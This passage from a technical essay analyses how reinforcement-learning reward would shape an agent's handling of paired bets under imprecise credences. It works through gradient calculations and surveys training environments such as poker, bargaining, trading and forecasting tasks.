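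Planning needs some memory. To refuse B when it comes alone but accept it after A, the policy has to receive some record of the earlier offer. Without one, the policy gets the same input in both situations, and reward from the paired bets will push it towards accepting B whether or not A came first. In that case, avoiding the loss starts to look like sharpening. A language model that works with the full transcript of its task has such a record, but a small game-playing agent that sees only the current screen may not.

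The argument also applies only to losses within an episode. Suppose half of all episodes offer only A and half only B, each time about a new fact of the same general kind. Suppose also that which bet is offered is independent of whether the fact is true. The worst-case planner declines every time and earns nothing. An agent that always accepts earns 2.5 per episode on average, however often the facts turn out true, because the two halves offset each other just as A and B do. No single episode contains an exploitable sequence, and no plan made within an episode can collect the 2.5. But training averages returns over episodes, so it favours accepting both bets, as an agent with a single credence between 0.4 and 0.6 would. So one-choice tasks with offers on both sides may do more to make an agent bet as if it had a single credence than the sequences that philosophers have argued about.

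## Calculation: how much training signal such series supply

It is easy to work out by hand how strongly Elga's two bets would push an agent that met them in training. Bet A loses 10 if it rains and wins 15 otherwise, and bet B wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 otherwise. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- A share f of all episodes contains the pair, and nothing else affects reward in those episodes.
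- It rains (H is true) in a fraction q of them, and the agent can't tell which.
- The agent accepts A with probability a and B with probability b, and the two choices are independent of each other and of the weather.
- Episodes without the pair have no effect on a and b.

On average, A is worth 15 − 25q and B is worth 25q − 10. The pair therefore adds this much to the expected return per episode:

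f[a(15 − 25q) + b(25q − 10)]

A policy gradient follows the slopes of this expression, which changes at the rate f(15 − 25q) as a rises and f(25q − 10) as b rises. These rates add up to 5f whatever q is, so at least one is always positive, and reward always pushes the policy towards accepting at least one of the bets.

| Share of episodes with rain | Push on A, divided by f | Push on B, divided by f |
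|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10 | −5 |
| 50% | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 70% | −2.5 | +7.5 |

When it rains in 70% of episodes, training makes the agent less likely to take A, because B alone earns 7.5 on average, while taking both bets guarantees a gain of only 5. Elga accepts that someone confident enough of rain may reasonably take B alone, and he objects only to refusing both.

A policy doesn't usually store a and b directly. If it computes a from a parameter through an S-shaped (logistic) function, the slope gains a factor of a(1 − a). That factor is 0.25 for an agent that accepts half the time and about 0.001 for one that accepts once in a thousand offers, so reward moves the second agent's parameter about 250 times more slowly. An agent that wavers between accepting and refusing, as maximality allows, is therefore much easier to train than one that reliably refuses, as the one-step worst-case rule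 requires.

### A sure loss gets no special weight

The expression has no ab term, so the reward lost by refusing both bets is the sum of the rewards lost by refusing A and refusing B. The fact that the missed gain was guaranteed doesn't change this loss. For the same reason, reward favours accepting both bets even when A and B come in separate episodes.

Single bets can train much more than this. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if H is true, which has probability q, and the ticket's price c varies from episode to episode. Buying is worth q − c on average, so it earns more than declining when the price is below q and less when the price is above q. With enough episodes at enough prices, the agent learns a single cutoff at q and bets as if q were its credence, even if each episode contains only one choice. This requires facts of the same kind to recur and the agent to recognise them as the same kind.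 For a new kind of fact, the agent's choice will depend on which familiar kinds the fact resembles.

Training on pairs may even leave an agent reluctant to accept B when training on single bets would correct this. Suppose the agent remembers what it did about A, and let b₀ be its probability of accepting B after refusing A. The slope for b₀ is f(1 − a)(25q − 10), which is zero once the agent always accepts A. If a planner always takes both bets when they come together, more pairs therefore give it no further training signal about how to treat B after refusing A. If it treats B offered alone the same way, it can remain reluctant to accept B there too.

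### How many episodes it takes

Let f be 0.0001 and q be 0.5. Accepting A then gains 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5, because the result is either 15 or −10. Over n accepted bets, the standard error of the average is 12.5/√n. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, n has to be (2 × 12.5/2.5)², which is 100. At one pair in every 10,000 episodes, this takes a million episodes.

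Gradient methods don't wait for statistical significance before they change a policy. The figure only says roughly when the accumulated push from the pair reliably exceeds the accumulated noise. It also counts accepted bets, since a refusal returns zero and gives no information about A, so reluctance multiplies the number of episodes:

| Share of episodes with the pair | Agent always accepts A | Accepts half the time | Accepts once in 1,000 offers |
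|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 2 million | 1 billion |
| 0.0001% | 100 million | 200 million | 100 billion |

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for early training, when the policy has barely changed. The number of episodes needed to find the sign of a slope grows with the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio. If all reward depends on a rare event, that ratio is at most the square root of the event's probability. Halving the event's frequency therefore at least doubles the minimum number of episodes needed.

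Treating A alone understates the training signal from the pair in one respect, because an agent that accepts both bets gets 5 whatever the weather, so its return contains no noise. For an agent that accepts each bet half the time, only the quarter of episodes in which it takes both contribute to the plain REINFORCE estimate of the benefit of raising both probabilities together. Episodes with one accepted bet push one probability up and the other down by the same amount, which cancels out, and episodes with no accepted bet return nothing. A two-standard-error signal therefore takes about 12 pairs, compared with about 100 single offers of A and another 100 of B. But an agent that seldom accepts either bet rarely takes both, so it gets little of this advantage. At an acceptance rate of 10%, it needs about 380 pairs, compared with about 520 single offers of each bet.

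Whether a million episodes is a lot depends on the training run. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes a robot-planning agent that collected 2,304 episodes over six rounds. A pair that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would probably not appear in a run that size. One run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 32 questions per training step and 16 attempts at each, so a million attempts would take about 1,950 steps. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2026 that the training system for its M2.5 model processed millions of samples a day. At that scale, even a pair that occurs once in 10,000 episodes could have an effect fairly quickly.

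Repeated attempts at one task shouldn't all count, though. If the fact behind H is part of the task, such as which module contains a bug, all 16 attempts share it. The estimate requires about 100 different facts. At this frequency, that takes a million different tasks, or 16 million episodes with 16 attempts at each.

### What the other tasks do

The calculation so far assumes that the other 9,999 episodes in every 10,000 contribute nothing to a and b, not even noise. They could instead each add noise with a standard deviation of 12.5, the same as the bet's, and no average push. The average signal per episode would then be 0.0001 × 2.5, or 0.00025, and the number of episodes needed would rise from a million to (2 × 12.5/0.00025)², or ten billion. With this noise, a pair that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many episodes, rather than ten times as many.

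Some evidence suggests that tasks disturb each other very little. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. They compared the parameter changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity between tasks was about 0.00001 after reinforcement learning and 0.1 or more after training on worked answers.

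Low similarity is weak evidence here, because sparse changes to a very large number of parameters tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Other experiments found damage that such measures do not detect. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to perpendicular throughout joint training, yet mathematics performance later fell. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that 9 of 16 repeated runs had gradients pointing in broadly the same direction, and that even these runs could substantially damage a task.

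Mixed training can also help. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025), agents trained on a mixture of four other simulated household chores succeeded at picking up and placing objects 82% of the time, against 63% for agents trained only on that chore. The effect can vary between problems in a single benchmark. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a model trained on several domains did better than one trained only on mathematics on 16 of 30 competition problems, and worse on 11. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), training on one domain after another made models forget the earlier domain and sometimes limited what they learned in the later one. *Maco-RL* (2026) finds that mixing three kinds of agent task used data more efficiently than separate training, but that reward collapsed when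 the updates alternated between tasks.

The most relevant case of transfer involves learning when to give up on a familiar action. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so the agent should switch after a few failures. The games had nine such rules. In 210 runs where switching was rare at the start, 138 runs learned to switch on no rule, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 learned it on some but not all. In one run, the agent never tried switching on one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points.

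If accepting unfamiliar bets is a general habit of this sort, other tasks could easily matter more than the pair. Suppose 1% of episodes reward boldness under uncertainty, and each transfers a tenth of a rain bet's push and a tenth of its noise. The number of episodes needed then falls from a million to about 17,000. If those episodes reward caution instead, their combined push is ten times that of the pair and in the opposite direction, so the agent learns to refuse. None of these experiments involved paired bets, so we can only guess which case is closer to the truth.

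### Longer episodes

Elga's pair needs two decisions, and adding more decisions to the episode doesn't increase the 5 that the agent misses. Longer episodes contain more possible pairs, 45 for ten decisions and 4,950 for a hundred, but most of these will concern unrelated facts.

A money pump is a series of trades that brings an agent back to what it started with, minus fees, so the agent's losses grow each time the series is repeated. Suppose an agent with a credence in rain from 0.1 to 0.8 holds A and can pay 1 to swap it for B. Maximality permits the swap because, at a credence of 0.8, it has an expected gain of 14 after the fee. Maximality also permits paying 1 to swap back because, at a credence of 0.1, that has an expected gain of 19 after the fee. After two swaps the agent holds A again and has lost 2, and after 200 swaps it has lost 200. The worst-case rule prevents this if the agent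 judges each holding by its lowest expected value. The agent would pay 1 to move from B to A, which raises that value from −7.5 to −5, but it wouldn't pay to move back.

So longer episodes should make reward act more strongly against permissive rules where somebody keeps offering trades, but for a single pair of bets they mostly add noise. Language-model agents often get one score at the end of an episode, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that a common training method then gives every step the same credit. If the rest of the episode varies with a standard deviation of 100, the estimate rises from 100 accepted bets to 6,500, even if the learner knows the average of the rest exactly. According to the paper, in tasks with rewards along the way, this method also includes rewards the agent has already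 received in the credit for the current step. Those past rewards don't depend on the current choice, so they average out of the gradient, but they make it noisier.

Methods that estimate the value of each intermediate step can reduce this noise. In a small text game, Wang and Ammanabrolu's 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 88% success with such a method (PPO) and 18% with the method that Mishra and colleagues analyse. Wang and Ammanabrolu also found that, in programming tasks, raising the limit from 10 tool calls to 40 and allowing more text increased success from 3% to 22%. Developers therefore have reasons unrelated to bets for lengthening episodes.

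### Discounting

When B directly follows A, the pair remains a sure gain as long as the discount factor γ is above 2/3. If B comes k steps after A, and each bet pays when the agent makes it, γᵏ must be above 2/3.

| Discount factor | Longest gap at which the gain is still certain |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 steps |
| 0.95 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 40 steps |
| 0.999 | 405 steps |
| 1 | No limit |

Smaller sure gains disappear sooner. If the break-even credences are 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves the gain certain for only 3 steps. But if both bets pay at the end of the episode, discounting shrinks them equally and the gain stays certain.

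The gradient does not change abruptly when the guarantee no longer holds. Discounting multiplies the push on B by γᵏ and leaves the push on A unchanged, so neither changes sign. At q = 0.5 and a gap of 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves B with about 37% of its undiscounted push. The 2/3 threshold matters much less for what the agent learns than for whether the sequence counts as exploitable.

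The definition of a step can matter more than the discount factor. Wang and Ammanabrolu's formula applies the discount from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next. At a factor of 0.99, the sure gain would then last for 40 tokens, or a sentence or two. They got 78% success without discounting (a factor of 1) and 66% at 0.99, with the other listed settings equal. Their default was 1, and at that setting the gap between the bets makes no difference.

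### Pass/fail rewards

Many tasks return only a pass or a fail. In these tasks, what the agent learns from the two bets depends on the pass mark.

| Series | Total | Pass mark 0 | Pass mark 5 | Pass mark 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Accept A only | −10 or 15 | Passes if dry | Passes if dry | Passes if dry |
| Accept B only | 15 or −10 | Passes if wet | Passes if wet | Passes if wet |
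| Accept both | 5 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

If the pass mark is 0, refusing both bets gets the same reward as accepting both, even though it gains 5 less. If the pass mark is 10, the agent can pass only by gambling on one of the bets.

The middle case is the only case where a guarantee earns extra reward. The agent passes in dry weather exactly when it has accepted A, and in wet weather exactly when it has accepted B. Its chance of passing is a(1 − q) + bq, so training pushes the agent towards accepting both bets at every q between 0 and 1. If it rains 90% of the time, A loses 7.5 on average, but this reward still trains the agent to accept it as insurance against dry weather. The philosophers' objection to refusing a sure gain fits this kind of reward better than expected return.

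When a longer task is scored pass/fail, a sure 5 changes the reward only if the rest of the episode leaves the agent just short of the pass mark. Suppose the total from the rest of the episode follows a bell curve centred on the pass mark, with a standard deviation of 100. The extra 5 then raises the chance of passing by about two percentage points. Detecting that would take about 2,500 episodes in which the agent accepts both bets, compared with 1,600 if the reward were the total itself. If the pass mark is two standard deviations above the average, the pass/fail figure rises to about 12,000. So pass/fail scoring can preserve some of the training signal from a small loss, but it removes most of it when the task is much too hard or much too easy.

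In Wang and Ammanabrolu's programming tasks, a model rewarded only for passing every test succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 4% before training. A model rewarded for the share of tests passed succeeded 22% of the time. Partial credit could also let small losses affect the reward, provided that the losses change something the tests measure.

### Groups in which every attempt scores alike

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method Mishra and colleagues analyse, samples several attempts at each task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and the difference determines how strongly training favours that attempt. If all attempts earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

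If an agent nearly always refuses, the attempts in a group will usually tie, meaning they all get the same score. Suppose the agent accepts with probability 0.001 on each attempt, and only acceptance changes the score. A group of N attempts then contains an acceptance with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 1.6% for a group of 16 and about 6% for a group of 64. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an earlier method that made ties less likely by raising the number of attempts per group from 16 to 512. Here that would raise the probability to 40%. But splitting the same 512 attempts into 32 groups of 16 would give an average of 0.51 groups with an acceptance, so larger groups don't help if the total number of attempts is fixed.

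Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found the same thing in their puzzle. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the groups contained 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

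If the figure of 35 carried over to Elga's pair, an agent that accepts once in a thousand attempts would need about 5.6 million groups of 64, or 360 million attempts, for even odds at f = 0.0001. That is a large assumption, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues warn that the threshold is specific to their puzzle and training method, and their largest model had only 85 million parameters. Still, their results suggest that a shortage of successes can make further successes less likely as well as delay learning. When the switch was too rare for any run to learn it, training cut the small probability that the agent had given it by between a quarter and a half.

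Ties are also common on ordinary tasks. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found that only about 34% of groups of eight had mixed results for the smallest model, and 44–49% did for the larger ones. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the rate of groups with no gradient differs drastically between tasks in mixed training. Some methods drop tied groups and sample new tasks to replace them. That saves computation, but it would also remove the pair from training whenever every attempt refuses. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) can break some ties by grading the quality of attempts with the same outcome. A quality score would help here only if it gave credit for the missed 5.

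People who build training tasks try to avoid ties from the start. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for Epoch AI, a research group. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the agent passes a task only by accepting, and accepts once in a thousand attempts, the task would usually fail this check. The builder might conclude that the task was impossible, although *REIN* (2026) calculates that 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.57% at 95% confidence.

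Reward will probably seldom turn a firm habit of refusing into one of accepting unless something else first makes acceptance more common. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives some support for this at the level of single tokens. It looks at positions where reinforcement learning had changed a language model's predictions a lot. With one training method, only about 5% of the new top choices had a probability below 1% before training, and with another almost none did. An agent that wavers doesn't have this problem, because if it accepts half the time, a group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of refusals.

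### Rare traps and irreversible mistakes

In the expected return, a large loss can make up for a low frequency. A trap that appears once in a million episodes and loses the learner 250 lowers the average return by 0.00025 per episode, as much as always refusing one rain bet that appears once in 10,000 episodes. But the learner has to encounter the trap to learn from it. A run of a million episodes has a 37% chance of never containing it, and it takes about three million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

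Some training methods also ignore the size of the loss. The version of GRPO that Zhu and colleagues analyse divides each attempt's difference from the group's mean reward by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. If one attempt in a group of 64 falls into a trap and the others all score alike, its adjusted score is −√63, or about −7.9, whether the trap lowers the reward by 5 or 5,000. Pass/fail scoring has a similar effect because every failure gets the same score. With either method, making a trap a hundred times rarer reduces its effect on training to roughly a hundredth, however large the loss.

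The choice of algorithm matters for rare successes too. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) tests a five-step task in which only a perfect series of actions earns a positive reward. Such a series appeared in one episode in a thousand. The new method gives extra weight to results that are both surprising and good. It learned from these rare successes, while the standard methods needed them to be much more frequent. A method like this might also learn to take a rare sure gain, but the extra weight is for successes, so the test gives little indication of how fast it would learn from a rare disaster.

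Irreversible mistakes greatly reduce an agent's reward because the losses continue until the episode ends. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step and deletes a database that it needs for all later steps. It loses 990 if 990 steps remain, and 10 if 10 remain. Discounting limits the loss to 99 at a factor of 0.99 and to 9 at a factor of 0.9, even if the episode never ends. A simulated environment also resets after each episode, so the agent's training reward never reflects damage that would have lasted longer.

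Large losses don't always count against set-valued beliefs. Suppose an action usually earns 1 but sometimes destroys the agent's work, a loss of 1,000, and the agent's set of probabilities for disaster runs from 0 to 1%. Under the worst-case rule, it declines, because at 1% the action loses about 9 on average. If the true rate is 0.01%, declining gives up about 0.9 each time, so acting earns more reward. If the true rate is 0.2%, acting loses about 1 each time, so declining is better. A short run can still train the agent to act in the second case, because there is about a 55% chance that 300 actions produce no disaster and every one of them earns a reward.

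## Surveys of training environments: where such series occur

The calculations so far depend on an assumed rate of exploitable sequences in training. Two recent studies describe the environments in which AI systems train, but neither includes a count of sequences of bets. Any estimate therefore has to come from examining whether particular kinds of task could contain an exploitable sequence.

### What the two surveys cover

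Barber and Denain held nine interviews by call and nine in writing with people who build or use training environments. An environment here consists of the actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as a set of files or a simulated app. A task adds a prompt and a grader, which is typically a program that runs tests or a language model that follows a scoring guide.

Interviewees described mathematics and coding as the most common kinds of task, though one thought mathematics might be shrinking. They expected fast growth in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. They also reported growing interest in long tasks that span several applications and in tasks where the model interacts with a user over several turns. None of the sample tasks involves betting, including the one that uses a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, a tool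 for traders, where the model has to look up companies' growth rates.

These samples may not be typical, because much of the market is private. AI companies build some environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one. Sellers often don't know whether a customer uses a task for reinforcement learning or to produce worked examples for a model to imitate, so even a complete list of what they sell wouldn't show how often any model trains on each task.

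Published environments are easier to study than unpublished ones. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 papers and analysed over 200 influential environments in depth. They labelled the influential ones by hand and used a language model to label the rest, with checks on a 5% sample. The labels include whether an environment has one agent or several, whether it hides information, and whether rewards come often or only at the end.

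The paper gives no totals for these three labels, but Luo and colleagues have released the data needed to count them. Its lists of representative examples contain 35 single-agent and 37 multi-agent entries, but these illustrations don't show the overall proportions. The paper does give shares by subject for environments outside the language-model literature. Games fell from 12.6% in 2015–2019 to 3.0% since 2020, and robotics fell from 30.4% to 15.9%. Optimisation and operations, which include supply chains and power grids, now make up 48.6%.

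These are shares of published research rather than of training. The main collection includes only papers with enough citations (at least 8 for papers from 2024–2025 and at least 80 for those from 2013–2016). Each environment counts equally, whether agents have trained in it for a hundred episodes or a billion.

Even totals for hidden information wouldn't show how often exploitable series of bets arise. Luo and colleagues class mathematics as fully observable because the problem statement contains everything needed to solve it, but a model can still be very unsure of the answer. They class large codebases as partly hidden because an agent has to run searches and tests to find out what is in them. A codebase doesn't necessarily offer the agent any bets on what it will find.

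### Checking environments one type at a time

An environment can produce a pair of bets like Elga's only if it has at least two choices that depend on the same uncertain fact, payoffs that offset each other, rewards that add up, and no decisive news between the choices. The table below also makes two assumptions about the agent: it has a wide range of probabilities, and it decides one step at a time.

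The table also has a column for searches that reduce reward, like the hunt for a bug in which each wrong look was penalized. Two rows cover bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options (called arms) whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The entries are judgements based on descriptions of the tasks, and nobody has checked them by counting.

| Environment | Paired bets? | Costly search? | Reason |
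|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with one answer | No | Rarely | The model submits one answer, and nothing offsets it |
| Repository bug fix | Almost never | Only if wrong looks lose reward | Tests check the final code, not the route to it |
| Shopping site | Almost never | Only if wrong looks lose reward | The agent can compare listings before it commits |
| Spreadsheet | No | Rarely | The data are in front of the agent |
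| Bandit with unrelated arms | No | No | Staying with a safe arm may be right |
| Bandit with opposed arms and an option to pass | Yes | Yes | Trying both arms guarantees a gain |
| Poker | No | No | A player can't back both sides of a hand |
| Bargaining over one item | No | Rarely | There is one sale, and a rejected offer usually loses nothing |
| Stock trading | Sometimes | No | Buying and selling offset each other until the price moves |
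| Market making | Yes, if both trades go through in time | No | Buying low and selling high is a sure gain |
| Forecasting question | No | Rarely | The agent states one probability per question |

Most of the commercial tasks fail the test because the grader scores only the end result. A model may try several approaches to a mathematics problem, but its reward depends on one answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPIRAL* that training on single-turn tasks reduces to a "contextual bandit problem", which has one choice per episode.

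An agent repairing a repository often has to search through its files, but if the tests check only the final code, opening the wrong file doesn't lower the reward. The agent then gains nothing by giving up, unless the designer deducts reward for long attempts or for each tool use. Similarly, an agent that sets up one database and then builds on another loses reward only if the time spent on the first makes it exceed the time limit.

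In bandit problems, a cautious agent can miss a lot of reward even when there is no exploitable sequence. Suppose one arm always pays 0.4, and another pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.8. A one-step worst-case agent picks the safe arm every time and earns 40 in 100 rounds. If the other arm's probability is 0.8, always choosing that arm would have earned about 80. But if it is 0.1, the safe arm is better, so no other series of choices does better in every possible case.

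A sequence is exploitable only if the arms offset each other and the agent can pass. The problem then has the same structure as the bug search, where giving up earned less than trying one place and then the other. If the agent can't pass, it has to try an arm and so learns which one is better.

### Poker

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained language models on three games, including Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. The players can then bet one more chip or pass. *Stratagem* (2026) also uses Kuhn poker for training.

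Suppose an agent holds the Queen and its opponent bets. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if the opponent holds the Jack and loses 2 if the opponent holds the King, so calling is better when the probability of the Jack is above 25%. An agent that knows little about how often this opponent bluffs might give that probability a range of 10% to 80%, and the worst-case rule then makes it fold. Folding every time can lose many chips, but no second bet offsets the first, because a player who has called can't also bet that the opponent holds the King.

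The closest case to an exploitable sequence arises when the agent holds the Queen and moves first. If the opponent never calls a bet with the Jack and always calls with the King, then passing and calling any bet never does worse than betting at once, and it does better if the opponent bluffs with the Jack. An agent that can't tell whether it would later call or fold may still bet at once. But the result is often the same either way, so betting at once doesn't leave the agent worse off in every case.

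Liu, Yu and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A guaranteed gain in chips therefore affects the reward only if it changes the result. *MAGE* (2026) instead uses a Kuhn poker prompt that tells the model to maximise its total chips over the long run. This goal is closer to the additive rewards that Elga's argument requires.

Poker may still encourage models to reason with single probabilities. Liu, Yu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and found explicit expected-value calculations in 78% of them late in training. These calculations also appeared in 28% of the models' solutions to mathematics problems. To calculate an expected value this way, a model must pick one number for each probability. Nobody tested whether this habit affects how the models bet when their evidence is vague.

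### Bargaining

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to negotiate as a buyer on 802 products. The buyer has a budget B and the seller has a hidden cost C. A deal at price P gives the buyer a reward of (B − P)/|B − C|, limited to between −1 and 1. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, for example, a deal at $35 gives a reward of 0.75. Walking away gives 0, and proposing more than the budget gives −1.

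The buyer's offers all depend on the same unknown cost, but the buyer buys only once, so two offers can't offset each other. An offer within the budget also can't lead to a negative reward, so even a buyer that assumes the worst has no reason to walk away.

The trained buyer did perform poorly for a while, but for a different reason. By the 12th training iteration, it had learned to open with offers so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. Its results began to recover after about the 20th iteration.

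In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the model plays a seller that negotiates with three buyers at once. This is closer to having several bets on offer, but the episode ends with the first deal, so the seller can accept at most one offer. The same limit applies in the version of the rain example where the agent can't take both bets.

### Trading and forecasting

Among the documented examples, market making is the closest match to Elga's bets. A market maker offers to buy an asset at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one. Suppose its estimates of a share's value run from $90 to $110, and it can buy at $99 and sell at $101. Either trade alone could bring anything from a $9 loss to an $11 gain, so an agent that judges each trade separately by its worst case refuses both. Making both trades would earn it $2 whatever the share was worth.

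*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) describes an agent trained on this kind of task, with realised profit as its reward. One version's reward stayed flat for long stretches, apparently because the agent was trading as little as possible. A second version, with an extra penalty in its loss function for holding too much stock or too little cash, earned consistently more, so profitable trades were probably available to the first version as well.

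The paper suggests that the agent in the first version may have learned that most trades would lose money. That would explain why it appears to refuse both bets, without assuming a set-valued belief. The gain is also less certain than in my example of the $99 and $101 trades, because the price can move between one trade and the next. The agent must also own stock before it can sell any, because the episode ends if its inventory falls below zero.

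In *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026), the agent buys, sells or holds several stocks at each step. Its reward is the change in the value of its account, minus trading costs, so rewards add up across steps. An agent that follows maximality could buy a stock and sell it before the price moves, losing two fees with no gain. This can happen without a bookie, as long as the market lets the agent both buy and sell.

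Other trading tasks contain no sequence of this kind:

- *Trading-R1* (2025) defines its market reward for a single decision, such as "buy" or "strong sell".
- *AlphaQuanter* (2025) gives −1 for trading against a strong trend and −0.75 for failing to trade on one. Even if a correct trade earned nothing, buying in a strong trend would beat holding whenever the trend had more than a 25% chance of being upward. This acts directly on an agent that likes to sit out.
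- *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) has many trading periods, but the agent learns the asset's value at the start of each one, and the next value is independent of the last. Only the rule that sets the price stays both unknown and the same.

Long business simulations may be more likely to contain such series. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) has a model run a simulated business for a quarter. The model can order from a supplier and also pay for local cover in case the supplier delivers too little, so some of its choices offset each other. During training, though, its reward depends only on whether profit beat a reference figure.

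In its worst test quarter, the untrained model drew the wrong conclusion from one normal onion order. It then switched off its cover in 31 calls over two days and ended up 441 kg short. The shortfall came from a mistake about the facts, which an agent with a single credence could easily have made.

Training on prediction markets mostly rewards forecasts rather than bets. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a 35-billion-parameter model on market questions with two possible outcomes. The model learned when to stop looking for evidence, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt while its accuracy rose. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also uses questions from prediction markets, but another model grades the forecaster's work against a scoring guide.

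The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes training with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

A reward of this kind is equivalent to a large collection of single bets. Suppose tickets that pay 1 if H is true are on sale at every price between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and the agent buys all those priced below p. Its total profit is p − p²/2 if H is true and −p²/2 if H is false. In both cases, the profit equals minus half the Brier score, plus an amount that depends only on whether H is true.

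One forecasting question therefore has the same effect as many bets at different prices, and it requires the agent to state a single number. This puts pressure on the agent towards sharpening much more directly than a pair of bets does. The agent could still learn to report a number in forecasting tasks without acting on it elsewhere.

### Traps that arise by chance and opponents that set them

In most of these environments, nobody is trying to exploit the agent, so it meets a bad series of bets only by chance. Udell, in *Agency and Coherence*, a post he labels "spitballing", argues that other agents greatly increase the pressure to be coherent. He imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes. Some of them go in circles, turning one situation into a second, then a third, and then back into the first. In a lifeless environment, these replicators waste resources only when they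 happen to meet a situation that triggers the cycle, but coherent agents, once present, actively exploit them.

Udell notes that developers generally train models alone, where the pressure toward coherence is weaker, but he thinks this pressure will add up with enough training. A commenter objected that coherence may put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose two agents race, and any mistake loses the race. The coherent agent takes 1 unit of time per step, while a less careful one takes 0.99 but makes a mistake in 1% of steps. The less careful agent wins if it makes no mistakes, which has probability 0.99ⁿ over n steps and stays above one half up to 68 steps. The commenter accepts that this argument no longer applies once a coherent agent can exploit the other's mistakes.

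Gentle pressure also doesn't accumulate if the agent never tries the better series, because reward can't reinforce choices it doesn't make. So it matters whether training with other agents produces the exploiters Udell has in mind.

In self-play, a model trains by playing against copies of itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that their model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. When they instead trained a model against a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. They interpret this as the model exploiting a static strategy. The reward in that case taught the model to find another player's weaknesses, which doesn't necessarily remove its own.

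An opponent that keeps improving will find some of those weaknesses. If an agent always folds the Queen, the opponent can bet whenever it holds the Jack. The opponent then chooses its bets to profit from the agent's pattern, as a bookie does. But an agent with a single credence of 20% that the opponent holds the Jack would also fold every time and lose just as much, so the opponent profits from the folding whether or not the agent's belief is set-valued.

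Reward can correct this by making the agent call more often. In the standard solution of Kuhn poker, the second player calls a bet with the Queen a third of the time. A well-trained player's choices can therefore look inconsistent from one hand to the next.

Competition should also make Elga's original bets rarer. Together they give the agent a sure gain of 5 at the other side's expense, so a capable opponent in a zero-sum game has no reason to offer them. It would rather offer the reverse pair, in which the agent wins 10 or loses 15 on each bet and is sure to lose 5 overall. Only a permissive rule such as maximality lets an agent accept both of those bets, so a real bookie would not try to exploit the caution of an agent that judges bets by their worst case.

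An opponent can set such a trap only if it can invent bets on uncertain events. Kuhn poker doesn't allow this, since it has only one size of bet. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained on Simple Negotiation, where players propose their own trades of wood and gold tokens. However, each player presumably knows what the tokens are worth to it, so a series of swaps can exploit its arithmetic mistakes but not a gap in its preferences.

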